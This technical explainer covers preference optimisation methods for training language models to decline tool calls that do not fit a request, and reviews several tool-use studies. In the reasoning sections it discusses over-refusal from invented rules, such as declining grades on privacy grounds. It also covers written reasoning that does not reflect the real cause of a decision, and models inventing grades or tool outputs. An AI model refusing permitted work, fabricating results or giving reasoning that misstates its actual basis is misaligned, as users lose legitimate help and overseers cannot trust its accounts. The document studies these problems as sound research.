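Training needs to make the model less likely to call a tool when none fits, without losing useful calls. Preference optimisation attempts this with pairs of responses, making the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an older two-stage procedure. Developers first trained a separate model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores.

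### From a reward to a loss

Suppose that every response *y* to a prompt *x* earns a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which is high for declining the request for grades and low for calling the records tool. A model trained only to maximise this reward might drift into strange text that happens to score well. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training:

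```
maximise the average of   r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) )
```

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and πref(*y*|*x*) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The average runs over responses that the model itself would write. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective has a known form:

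```
π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides the results by their total, *Z*(*x*), so that they add up to one. A smaller β gives the reward more influence relative to the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model calls the records tool 95% of the time and declines 5% of the time, and that declining earns a reward of 1 and calling earns 0. The best model then declines 12.5% of the time with β at 1, 28% with β at 0.5, and 99.9% with β at 0.1.

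This formula is hard to use directly because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by solving for the reward instead:

```
r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / πref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

They then assumed that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, where σ is again the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels. The last step is to replace the ideal model π* with πθ, the model in training, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge prefers the chosen response:

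```
loss = −log σ( β [ (log πθ(chosen)   − log πref(chosen))
                 − (log πθ(rejected) − log πref(rejected)) ] )
```

Each inner bracket measures, in nats, how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. A gain of one nat multiplies the response's probability by about 2.72. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The loss for a pair needs only four such sums, so DPO requires no separate scoring model, and the model doesn't generate new responses during training.

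### Two outcomes with the same loss

The table applies the formula to one pair with β set to 0.1.

| Situation | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 nats | −3 nats | 5 nats | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −2 nats | −7 nats | 5 nats | 0.474 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log σ(0), or −log 0.5, which is 0.693. With a gap of five nats, multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss falls to −log 0.622, or 0.474.

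With β at 0.5, the same gap would reduce the loss to 0.079, leaving little to gain from further change. With β at 0.1, the gap would have to reach 25 nats to give the same loss. A low β therefore lets training move the model further from the reference. The gap also affects the size of each update through a weight that starts at 0.5. The weight falls towards zero as the gap widens and rises towards one if the model has moved the wrong way. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

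The last two rows of the table have the same loss because the loss depends only on the gap, but the results are very different. If the chosen response is a correct refusal to fetch grades, it has become about seven times more likely in one row and about seven times less likely in the other.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it "likelihood displacement" when the probability of chosen responses falls while the loss improves. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses. This is harmless if it goes to a different wording of the same refusal, but if it goes to "Which term do you mean?" or to an invented grade, the model has become worse at the task even though its loss has improved.

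In their smallest experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time to prefer the one-word response "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Over ten runs, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain that the model represents each word as a list of numbers, and that training pushes it along the difference between the lists for the two words. Because "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, that part largely cancels, and what remains can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

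Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of declining. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, and the researchers marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a scoring model picked the better one. The training was meant only to make the model refuse, but its refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For tool use, this suggests pairing a refusal with a bad tool call rather than with a worse refusal.

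Razin and colleagues also devised a score for finding harmful pairs in advance:

```
score = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)
```

*S* is the sum of the model's final-layer activations over a response, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a general chat dataset, groups with higher scores always produced more displacement. The number of differing characters between two responses, which earlier researchers had suspected, did not predict displacement.

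### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedy is to remove the harmful pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates dropped again. Discarding so much data is practical only if pairs are easy to make.

A second approach adds an imitation term to the loss, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did:

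```
total loss = DPO loss − α × log πθ(chosen) / (number of tokens in chosen)
```

The constant α sets the strength of the extra term. With α at 1 and a chosen response of 50 tokens, raising the response's log-probability by two nats lowers the total loss by 0.04, and reducing it by two nats raises the total loss by 0.04, so the two outcomes in the table no longer have the same total. In the experiments on unsafe requests, such a term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

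*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the DPO loss itself with one that has separate terms for the chosen and rejected responses. In the APO-zero version, the push to lower the rejected response's probability fades once that response has become much less likely, while the push to raise the chosen response's probability can continue.

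Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason for the problem in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the training pairs. If some response outside the pairs would earn at least as much reward as those in them, the best model under that objective gives every response in the pairs at most 37% of its original probability, including the chosen ones. Their loss, SquaredPO, in effect increases β for a response as its probability falls. SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO when they used it to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts.

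*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a loss term that limits these drops.

The harm from displacement depends on how many responses would be acceptable. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A call for student 4417's record has practically one correct form, while a refusal to fetch grades can be worded well in many ways. Displacement may therefore do more damage when the chosen response is a call.

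### A reasoning pair and its mirror

A reasoning pair includes the written reasoning as well as the final decision. Here is one for the request "What are student 4417's grades?", where the only tool is the `get_student_record` function described earlier.

```
Shared opening
  The user wants the grades of student 4417. I have one tool,
  get_student_record, and the user gave the ID it needs.
```

Rejected continuation
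  Grades are part of a student's record, so this will return them.
  Call: get_student_record(student_id = "4417")

Chosen continuation
  Its description lists name, date of birth, home address and year
  of enrolment. Grades are not listed, and I have no other tool.
  Reply: I can't retrieve grades with the tools I have.
```

The rejected reasoning is wrong because it assumes that a "record" includes grades. The chosen reasoning compares what the user wants with what the tool description lists.

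If declining were the preferred response in every training pair, the model could reduce its loss just by declining more often. The remedy is to add mirror pairs, in which a tool fits and declining is the rejected response. The hardest mirror pairs keep the request and the tool's name from the original pair and change only the tool's description.

```
New description
  Returns a student's name, date of birth, year of enrolment and grades.

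Shared opening
  (as before)

Rejected continuation
  Student records hold personal details, and schools keep grades
  elsewhere.
  Reply: I can't retrieve grades with the tools I have.

Chosen continuation
  Its description lists name, date of birth, year of enrolment and
  grades, so it returns what the user wants.
  Call: get_student_record(student_id = "4417")
```

Suppose the model ignores the description and makes refusals more likely, so that the gap between refusing and calling widens by five nats in both cases. With β at 0.1, the loss on the original pair falls from 0.693 to 0.474, but the loss on the mirror pair rises to 0.974. The average therefore rises from 0.693 to 0.724. Making calls more likely in both cases would raise it in the same way. To reduce the loss on both pairs, the model has to respond to the difference between the descriptions.

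Existing training sets contain related safeguards. Ross and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones, then added an equal number of pairs in which the chosen response is always a tool call. In their work on reliability alignment, Xu and colleagues ranked a correct call above asking the user or changing tools, and both of those above an unsuitable call. But pairs that offer only calling or declining leave out other good responses. For example, the model that Kovalenko and Redchych trained on near-miss refusals often stopped asking for confirmation before irreversible actions, although they used imitation rather than preference pairs. Adding pairs in which asking the user is the chosen response would cover such cases.

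### What the rejected reasoning adds

Supervised fine-tuning would use only the chosen reasoning. This teaches the model what a good response looks like, but not which similar responses to avoid, and it can make those more likely too. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B to imitate correct solutions to maths problems, incorrect solutions also became more likely, and their probability stayed close to that of the correct ones. In the grades example, imitation would make the opening more likely, and the opening leads to the bad call as readily as to the refusal.

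A pair with a shared opening avoids this, because the opening contributes the same amount to both log probabilities:

```
log π(chosen)   = log π(opening) + log π(chosen continuation | opening)
log π(rejected) = log π(opening) + log π(rejected continuation | opening)
```

The shared opening cancels out when the loss subtracts one response's score from the other's, so only the text after the split affects training. In the grades pair, that text begins exactly where the rejected reasoning goes wrong. Two responses written separately would probably also differ in length, tone and order, and the model could reduce its loss by learning any of those differences.

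Several methods for mathematics use this. *Step-Controlled DPO* creates rejected solutions that start to contain errors at a specified step. *Step-DPO* (2024) treats the correct steps so far as part of the prompt and trains only on the next one, where the rejected solution makes its first mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) responds to the limitation that Step-DPO optimises only one step. This limitation could be serious for tool use. A pair cut off after the first faulty sentence would teach the model not to assume that records include grades, but it would leave out the call and the refusal.

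D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the value of small differences between paired answers to general questions. For one set of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo minimally improved answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and each improved version became the chosen response. For another set, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answers from scratch. A third set paired two of Llama's own answers, with GPT-4 Turbo picking the better one. The table shows Llama's largest gain during training, in percentage points, for each of two versions of a benchmark.

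| Source of the pairs | Plain DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision of Llama's answer | +0.6 and +5.1 | +7.7 and +6.0 |
| Separate answer by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.0 and −3.1 | −1.7 and −4.9 |
| Two of Llama's own answers | +4.0 and +5.2 | +4.7 and +5.4 |

Training on the minimal revisions worked far better than training on the separate answers, although GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen response in both sets. With plain DPO, however, the revisions worked no better than pairs of Llama's own answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that DPO raised the probability of chosen responses early in training and lowered it later, which may explain why DPO gained less from the revisions.

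This advice is in some tension with the findings on displacement, because responses that share most of their text may also have high similarity scores. The two are compatible if a pair shares its opening but ends in opposite decisions. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers. But they studied unsafe requests, and a long shared opening might still give a tool call and a refusal a high score. Anyone building reasoning pairs for tools could calculate the scores before training, which takes one pass through the data.

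### Rewards that say how much better

Lambert notes that DPO gives every preference pair equal weight. This suits tool use poorly, because a mistaken refund matters much more than a needless question.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a method, abbreviated to RPO, that takes the size of the difference into account. NVIDIA had introduced it a year earlier. A separate reward model scores both responses, and training tries to make the gap in the language model match the gap in the scores:

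```
model's gap  = β [ change in log π(chosen) − change in log π(rejected) ]
target gap   = η [ score(chosen) − score(rejected) ]
loss         = distance between the model's gap and the target gap
```

The constant η converts scores to the right scale, and the distance can be half the squared difference or a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Suppose the target gap is 2.5 for refusing rather than issuing a mistaken refund, and 0.5 for refusing rather than asking a useless question. With β at 0.1, the model would meet these targets with gaps of 25 and 5 nats. The loss rises again if the gaps grow beyond those points. DPO is the special case where the target is infinite, so a wider gap always reduces the loss.

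A finite target removes the incentive to keep widening the gap, which may limit displacement but doesn't rule it out, because RPO also depends only on the gap. A pair meets a target of 0.5 if the chosen response gains two nats and the rejected one loses three, but also if the chosen response loses two and the rejected one loses seven. The method also needs a reward model that can detect when a tool doesn't fit, and one that makes the same mistake about student records would set the wrong target. Ross and colleagues trained their models with RPO and found that a β of 0.05, half the value in the worked example, gave the best results on tool benchmarks.

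### Iterative reasoning preference optimisation

Pang and colleagues' method has a similar abbreviation, Iterative RPO, but does not use graded rewards. It was an early way to make reasoning pairs without asking anyone to write them. They started with the chat version of Llama 2 70B and about 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K, then repeated the following cycle four times.

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem, with its reasoning.
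2. A program compares each final answer with the known answer.
3. The program makes ten pairs per problem, each with a right solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected.
4. DPO with the imitation term trains the model on these pairs, using the model from the start of the cycle as the reference.

Accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one cycle and 81.6% after four. After one cycle, imitating only the correct solutions gave 65.2%, and plain DPO on the same pairs, which lacks the imitation term, gave 61.8%. Using the rejected solutions therefore beat imitation alone only when the loss included the imitation term. The probability of the correct solutions rose during training with that term but fell without it, and Pang and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the 11-point gap between plain DPO and the full method.

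The same cycle could work for tools. A model would write several responses to the request for grades, and a program would check whether each one declined. The preference pairs would target the model's own mistakes because they would come from its own output. But if every response were a tool call, someone would have to supply a correct one. Pang and colleagues did this with human solutions when the model never found the right answer.

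### Whether the written reasoning drives the decision

Pang and colleagues checked only the final answers, so a solution could count as correct even if its reasoning was wrong. A similar problem could arise in tool use. A model might decline the request for grades because "sharing grades would breach the student's privacy". The decision is right, so the response would become a chosen example, but it would teach the model a rule that nobody gave it. The model might then refuse to fetch grades even when it had a suitable tool.

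Checking every step would remove such examples. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that training on individual steps produces more faithful reasoning than training on final answers alone. Yet even perfect examples don't guarantee that the model's decision depends on what it writes. The log probability of a response splits into two parts:

```
log π(reasoning and decision) = log π(reasoning) + log π(decision | reasoning)
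```

DPO adds the contributions of the reasoning and the decision together. If training opens a gap of five nats, 4.9 of them could come from the reasoning and 0.1 from the decision, and the loss would still be 0.474. This could happen because the reasoning usually has many more tokens than the decision. The model would have learned to write a careful comparison with the tool's description, but it might still call the tool. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar disconnect in the When2Tool experiments, where it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

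Conversely, the model may learn to decline directly from the prompt, without relying on the comparison it writes. Mirror pairs make it harder for the model to succeed by matching topics, but they don't prevent this, because the model can compare the request with the tool's description internally before it writes anything.

A researcher could test whether the written reasoning influences the model's decision by changing the reasoning and keeping the prompt the same. The trained model would receive the original description, which lists no grades, and its response would start with the reasoning from the mirror pair, which states that grades are listed. If the model then calls the tool, the written reasoning influences its decision. If it declines, it is relying on the description. A user who wants grades would be better off with the model that declines, because a false statement in its reasoning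 does not lead it to call the wrong tool. But a developer who reads that model's reasoning to learn why it declined could not assume that the reasoning gives the real cause.

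## What happened when models were trained on such pairs

At least four research teams have used preference pairs to teach models what to do when their tools are inadequate, and all four used simpler pairs than the grades example. They marked responses as chosen or rejected based on the action taken, such as calling a tool or declining, rather than the soundness of the reasoning. The results consistently show that this training can make a model decline more often, but its effect on ordinary tool tasks varied. In one experiment the model's score on those tasks fell by about a quarter, while in others it held steady or rose.

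### Relign and its two extra actions

Relign, a reliability alignment method from Xu and colleagues, gives models two alternatives to calling a tool. A model can output `ChangeTools` when the supplied tools don't suit the task, or `TalkToUser` when it lacks a necessary detail. Relign first teaches these "indecisive actions" by imitation, then uses DPO to teach the model when to prefer them.

The researchers applied Relign to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B struggled with complex tool tasks, so the researchers first trained both to imitate 5,000 ordinary examples from ToolBench, a large public collection of tool-use tasks. The third model, ToolLLaMA, came from the makers of ToolBench. Relign then had two stages.

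1. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 ToolBench tasks, left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones, and removed necessary details from the other 3,000. Each model learned by imitation to respond to the altered tasks with the matching indecisive action.
2. The model then attempted the 10,000 tasks itself, with ten samples per round. GPT-4o sorted the sampled steps into correct calls, indecisive actions and "hallucinated" calls. In the resulting pairs, a correct call beat an indecisive action, and both beat a hallucinated call. This gave between 14,000 and 19,000 pairs per model.

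RelyToolBench, the benchmark built to test the result, has 958 tasks: 348 solvable tasks from an earlier benchmark, the same 348 with unsuitable tools, and 262 versions with a necessary detail hidden. For each task, GPT-4o and some fixed rules determine what share of the model's calls were hallucinated, and the benchmark averages these shares. In a check, GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 92.7% of the time.

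The first three columns of figures below give the average share of hallucinated calls. The last gives Llama's reliable pass rate, which is the share of tasks passed minus the share in which a hallucinated call affected the result.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | ToolLLaMA 7B | Llama's reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 50.8% | 49.2% | 56.5% | 65.3% |
| Plus StepTool | 52.9% | 46.5% | 56.2% | 65.7% |
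| Plus imitation stage only | 23.4% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 69.6% |
| Plus DPO only | 46.1% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 66.3% |
| Plus both at the same time | 17.7% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 73.7% |
| Plus both in sequence (Relign) | 14.6% | 17.6% | 18.3% | 77.2% |

StepTool, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each step, hardly changed the share of hallucinated calls. Adding ordinary data did not help either. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of ToolBench examples from 1,000 to 5,000, Llama completed more tasks but hallucinated as often as before, or slightly more.

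Most of Relign's improvement came from imitation. DPO produced a further reduction of 8 to 11 percentage points when it followed the imitation stage, but did little for Llama and Qwen without it, probably because the pairs come from the model's own output. A model that almost never writes `ChangeTools` produces almost no pairs in which `ChangeTools` is the preferred response, so DPO has almost nothing to reinforce.

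The training doesn't seem to have made the models too reluctant to call tools. Xu and colleagues report improvements on the solvable tasks considered separately. Llama's ordinary pass rate also rose, from 82.6% to 87.7%, and the other two models improved too. The pass rate is weaker evidence because more than 60% of the tasks can't be solved, so a model must be able to pass many of them without doing what the user wanted. The gap between Llama's two pass rates narrowed from 17 percentage points before Relign to 10.5 afterwards, so in about one task in ten the model still passed with a result that depended on a bad call.

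The drop from 51% to 15% also includes faults other than force-fitting, because Xu and colleagues count those as hallucinations. Every kind of hallucination became rarer, but made-up arguments fell the most, particularly in tasks with unsuitable tools. GPT-4o labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so the models may have learned to match its particular judgements as well as to use tools properly.

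Relign's ranking also fails to distinguish between indecisive actions, so even a pointless "Which term do you mean?" ranks above a bad call to the student-records tool. A model could learn to replace force-fitting with useless questions, as the Qwen models tended to do on When2Call. `ChangeTools` suits a system that can supply other tools, but if the list of tools is fixed, someone still has to tell the user that the request can't be met.

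### Imitation and preference training on When2Call

Ross and colleagues made a training set to go with When2Call, using questions from APIGen instead of BFCL. They used it on two small NVIDIA models, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 4B and 8B, and trained three versions of each.

The baseline learned by imitating existing tool-use data and general material. The second version learned the same way from a similar mix, with When2Call's correct answers added in a ratio of two tool calls to every question or refusal. The third version started from the baseline and was trained further with reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), the variant of DPO that sets a target for the gap between two responses.

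| Model and training | When2Call F1 | When2Call accuracy | Invented tools | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, baseline | 31.9 | 49.1% | 19% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8B, imitation | 49.4 | 68.2% | 7.0% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8B, RPO | 52.4 | 70.0% | 1.2% | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| 4B, baseline | 29.7 | 47.8% | 16% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4B, imitation | 48.1 | 67.8% | 4.3% | 67.5% | 51.7% |
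| 4B, RPO | 51.0 | 69.1% | 1.9% | 77.4% | 54.0% |

(F1 combines how often a model gives a type of response when it should with how often it is right to give it, averaged over the types. It exposes a model that neglects one type, such as admitting inability.)

For the 8B model, RPO more than doubled the irrelevance score and left correct calling unchanged. Imitation also raised the irrelevance score but lowered correct calling by almost five points. Both methods lowered correct calling in the 4B model, imitation by 6.2 points and RPO by 3.9.

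On the multiple-choice version of When2Call, RPO led imitation by only about three points of F1. The lead was larger when the models wrote free replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them. The 8B model scored 57.1 after imitation and 66.1 after RPO, and the 4B model scored 48.6 and 64.3. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.6 by the same method. Ross and colleagues think the multiple-choice version understates their trained models' ability, because the models learned particular wordings for refusals and questions, and the prepared answers may use different ones. The trained models had an advantage over GPT-4 Turbo, since the same procedure produced their training questions and the test.

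The rejected responses may not fully explain RPO's better results, because the two runs also used different data. The imitation set had 6,000 When2Call questions, a third for each type of correct answer. The preference set had 10,500, of which 4,500 required a tool. RPO also got an equal number of extra pairs that matched a correct call with a version that was missing a required argument, had a wrong value, or left out one of several calls. These pairs, which had no equivalent in the imitation run, may explain why RPO preserved correct calling. RPO was also a separate stage after the baseline training, while the imitation run mixed all its data together.

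### A comparison on the same conversations

In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) included the control that the When2Call experiment lacks. They built 16,794 pairs of whole conversations from the Glaive v2 dataset. They started with conversations in which a request leads straight to a tool call, then had a language model remove details from the request and add the questions needed to recover them. They also deleted the necessary tool from the list, so that the right response was to decline. They used mismatched conversations as the rejected halves of the pairs, so that, for instance, a conversation that asks for missing details is preferred to one that makes them up.

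The main model was Llama 3 8B, which had already been trained to use tools by imitation. One copy was then trained to imitate only the chosen conversations, while others were trained on both conversations in each pair. The test was a Korean benchmark. Its published scores match sets of 70, 36 and 23 questions, so the table converts them to counts.

| Further training of Llama 3 8B | Correct calls (of 70) | Correct follow-up questions (of 36) | Correct refusals (of 23) |
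|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 23 | 19 |
| Imitation of chosen conversations | 32 | 29 | 21 |
| Plain DPO on the pairs | 60 | 29 | 20 |
| Full DiaTool-DPO | 60 | 33 | 21 |

Imitation taught the model to ask for missing details but nearly halved its correct calls. Plain DPO taught it to ask equally well without a similar loss. Since both methods used the same chosen conversations, the rejected ones must have made the difference, or at least the way DPO uses them. Jung and colleagues suggest that imitation showed the model many conversations containing questions but never contrasted situations that need a question with those that need a call. Each version was run only once, but a difference of 28 calls out of 70 is hard to attribute to chance.

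In the full method, Jung and colleagues rescaled the turns to adjust for length, because the longer conversation can otherwise dominate a pair. The chosen conversation was usually longer in the pairs about missing details and always shorter in the pairs about missing tools, where a refusal ends the conversation in one turn. The method also required a minimum gap between the two conversations. Its clearest benefit over plain DPO was four more correct follow-up questions.

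The evidence on declining is much weaker, because correct refusals rose only from 19 to 21 out of 23. A version of the model trained on a subset in which declining was never the chosen response also got 21 right. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that learning when to accept a call indirectly teaches a model when to reject one. A simpler explanation is that a test of 23 questions is too small to detect the effect.

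Their company's own 8B model got worse instead, falling from 21 correct refusals to 19. They blame the shortage of refusals among the pairs, but declining was also the rejected response in 5,303 pairs and the chosen one in only 1,129, so the training penalised a refusal almost five times as often as it favoured one. In the When2Call pairs, by contrast, the rejected answer was picked at random from the three wrong ones, so declining was chosen in 3,000 pairs and rejected in about 2,500.

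When that company model was trained with DPO without imitation training first, it made only 22 of the 70 calls correctly, while a copy that had only the imitation training made 63 correctly. This fits the Relign results, where DPO by itself did little. Pairs can teach a model to choose between responses, but the model must first be able to produce those responses.

### Repairing a model that almost never declined

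Yin and colleagues tested preference training on a harder case. They started with the Qwen2.5-7B model from their SynTool experiment, which had failed nearly all of their benchmark after reinforcement learning.

Their pairs covered two situations. When the necessary tool was missing, they preferred an honest admission to a response with an invented tool and output. When the tool was available, they preferred a correct call to an evasive refusal. They don't report how many pairs they used, how many covered each situation, or the value of β.

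| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failed, no tool | Failed, unrelated tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO undid a little over 60% of the rise in each failure rate, and about half of the gain in reward. One DPO run, with one set of pairs and one group of settings, can't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Other pairs might have reduced reward less.

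DPO may also have achieved no more than stopping the reinforcement learning early would have. If failures had risen in a straight line with reward, a model with a reward of 0.34 would have failed about 64% of the no-tool test and 78% of the unrelated-tool test. The DPO model's failure rates were modestly lower, by eight and seven points respectively. Failures may not have risen in a straight line, but testing the copies of the model saved during training would allow a direct comparison.

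The added instruction failed almost completely, and the researchers infer that the habit was too deeply ingrained for a prompt to correct. But the instruction only forbade calling tools the model had not been given. In the unrelated-tool test, the model is given the unsuitable tool, so calling it breaks no rule. In their published example of the full prompt, the researchers also tell the model that it needs to call functions to get information, and they never mention declining. A prompt with instructions for what to do when no tool fits would have been a fairer test.

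Better prompts may still have limits. Ke and colleagues tried three prompt styles with Qwen3 and found that the most emphatic one produced the fewest wrong calls, but that a strong ban on calling also reduced calls for requests the tools could handle. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied questions that a search tool could not answer, a different problem from coverage that calls for a similar admission. In its tests, an instruction raised the average rate of such admissions from 24.4% to 32.3% for three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, while a refusal message from the search tool itself raised it to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the instruction worked better than the message but only brought the rate to 17.3%.

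The same study includes Search-R1, a close relative of Yin and colleagues' model. Reinforcement learning taught it to search but never rewarded it for answering "unknown". Even when the search tool returned a refusal, Search-R1 gave that kind of answer less than 1% of the time.

### Pairs of whole reasoning traces

None of these four experiments shows what labelled reasoning would add. GPT-4o sorted Relign's steps by the action taken, the When2Call pairs contain short replies, and Jung and colleagues paired conversations by their sequence of questions, calls and refusals. Yin and colleagues used a model that reasons in writing, but they describe their pairs only as honest and made-up responses.

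*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* does pair whole reasoning traces, though for a different purpose. It concerns models that run Python code to solve mathematics problems they could have solved unaided. The researchers sampled 1,024 attempts on the GSM8K training problems and made pairs in which a solution with few or no tool calls was preferred to one with many. They trained two models on these pairs with DPO.

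After training, Qwen3-8B made 23% fewer tool calls, and ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use code, made 83% fewer. On GSM8K's test problems, accuracy rose from 86% to 90% for Qwen3-8B and from 87% to 94% for ReTool-32B. Results on harder problems were less consistent. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 33% on the AIME 2024 competition and rose from 27% to 33% on AIME 2025, though each has only 30 problems.

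So DPO on full traces can change how a model uses tools without ruining its reasoning, at least on problems like those it trained on. But the label in these pairs depends on the number of calls, and the code tool was always usable. Under the same rule, a response to the request for student 4417's grades would be preferred for making no call, whether it admitted that it couldn't get the grades or made them up. Pairs that teach a model whether its tools cover a request need a label that depends on whether the model read the tool descriptions correctly.

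There is also no direct evidence on whether including the reasoning in a pair matters. Testing this would require training two copies of a model on the same requests and final responses, one with the reasoning included in both halves of each pair and one without. For now, the case for reasoning pairs rests on results from mathematics and on the arguments about where two responses diverge.

### Why the cost varied so much

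The table lists the main results. The studies measured different things, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

| Study and model | Measure of the fault | Before → after | Measure of ordinary tool use | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucinated calls | 50.8% → 14.6% | Tasks passed | 82.6% → 87.7% |
| Ross and colleagues, 8B | Calls to irrelevant tools | 63.7% → 21.9% | Correct calls | 62.2% → 62.5% |
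| Ross and colleagues, 4B | Calls to irrelevant tools | 58.9% → 22.6% | Correct calls | 57.9% → 54.0% |
| Jung and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Failures to decline | 4 → 2 of 23 | Correct calls | 59 → 60 of 70 |
| Yin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Failures with no tool | 90.2% → 55.8% | SynTool reward | 0.45 → 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues' DPO results look weak beside those of RPO on When2Call, partly because the DPO model started out much worse. After DPO, it still failed more than half of the no-tool test, but its odds of responding properly without a tool (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) had risen about sevenfold, from 0.11 to 0.79. After RPO, the odds that Ross and colleagues' 8B model would avoid an irrelevant call had risen about sixfold, from 0.57 to 3.57. By this rough measure, DPO improved its model about as much as RPO did.

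The starting models also differed in how thoroughly they had already been trained for the tests. Yin and colleagues measured ordinary performance on SynTool, the tasks that reinforcement learning had just trained their model to do well, so almost any further training on something else could be expected to lower its score. The other models had learned tool use by imitation, and nobody had trained them to their limit on the tests that followed, so they had room to improve.

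Longer tasks, like those in SynTool, probably make the loss look worse too. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 86% of three-step tasks. If its accuracy per step falls to 90%, it finishes only 73%. Ross and colleagues tested ordinary calling on single requests, where the same drop would lower the score by five points. The model that Kovalenko and Redchych trained on near-miss refusals kept its accuracy on single calls but got worse at multi-step shop tasks, so the When2Call models might also have got worse in ways that single requests don't reveal. Length doesn't fully explain the loss, though, since Relign's tasks also allow several rounds of calls and its models improved.

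The content of the pairs may matter as much as any of this. Yin and colleagues guarded against over-refusal by including pairs in which a call is preferred to an evasive refusal. But those pairs teach only that the model should call, not which arguments to use or how to get the next call right. Half of Ross and colleagues' pairs taught that by preferring correct calls to damaged ones, and Relign's pairs included correct calls preferred to hallucinated ones. A follow-up could add such pairs to Yin and colleagues' training and check whether the reward still falls to 0.34.

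The mix of pairs can also become unbalanced by accident. *TOUMAII* (2026) describes a collection of 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, whose rejected responses come from models of several sizes. The smallest model failed mostly by making no call, in up to 75% of its rejected responses, while larger models were more likely to get an argument wrong. Training on the smallest model's failures would mostly teach a model to prefer making a call over making none, which is the habit that refusal pairs are meant to correct.

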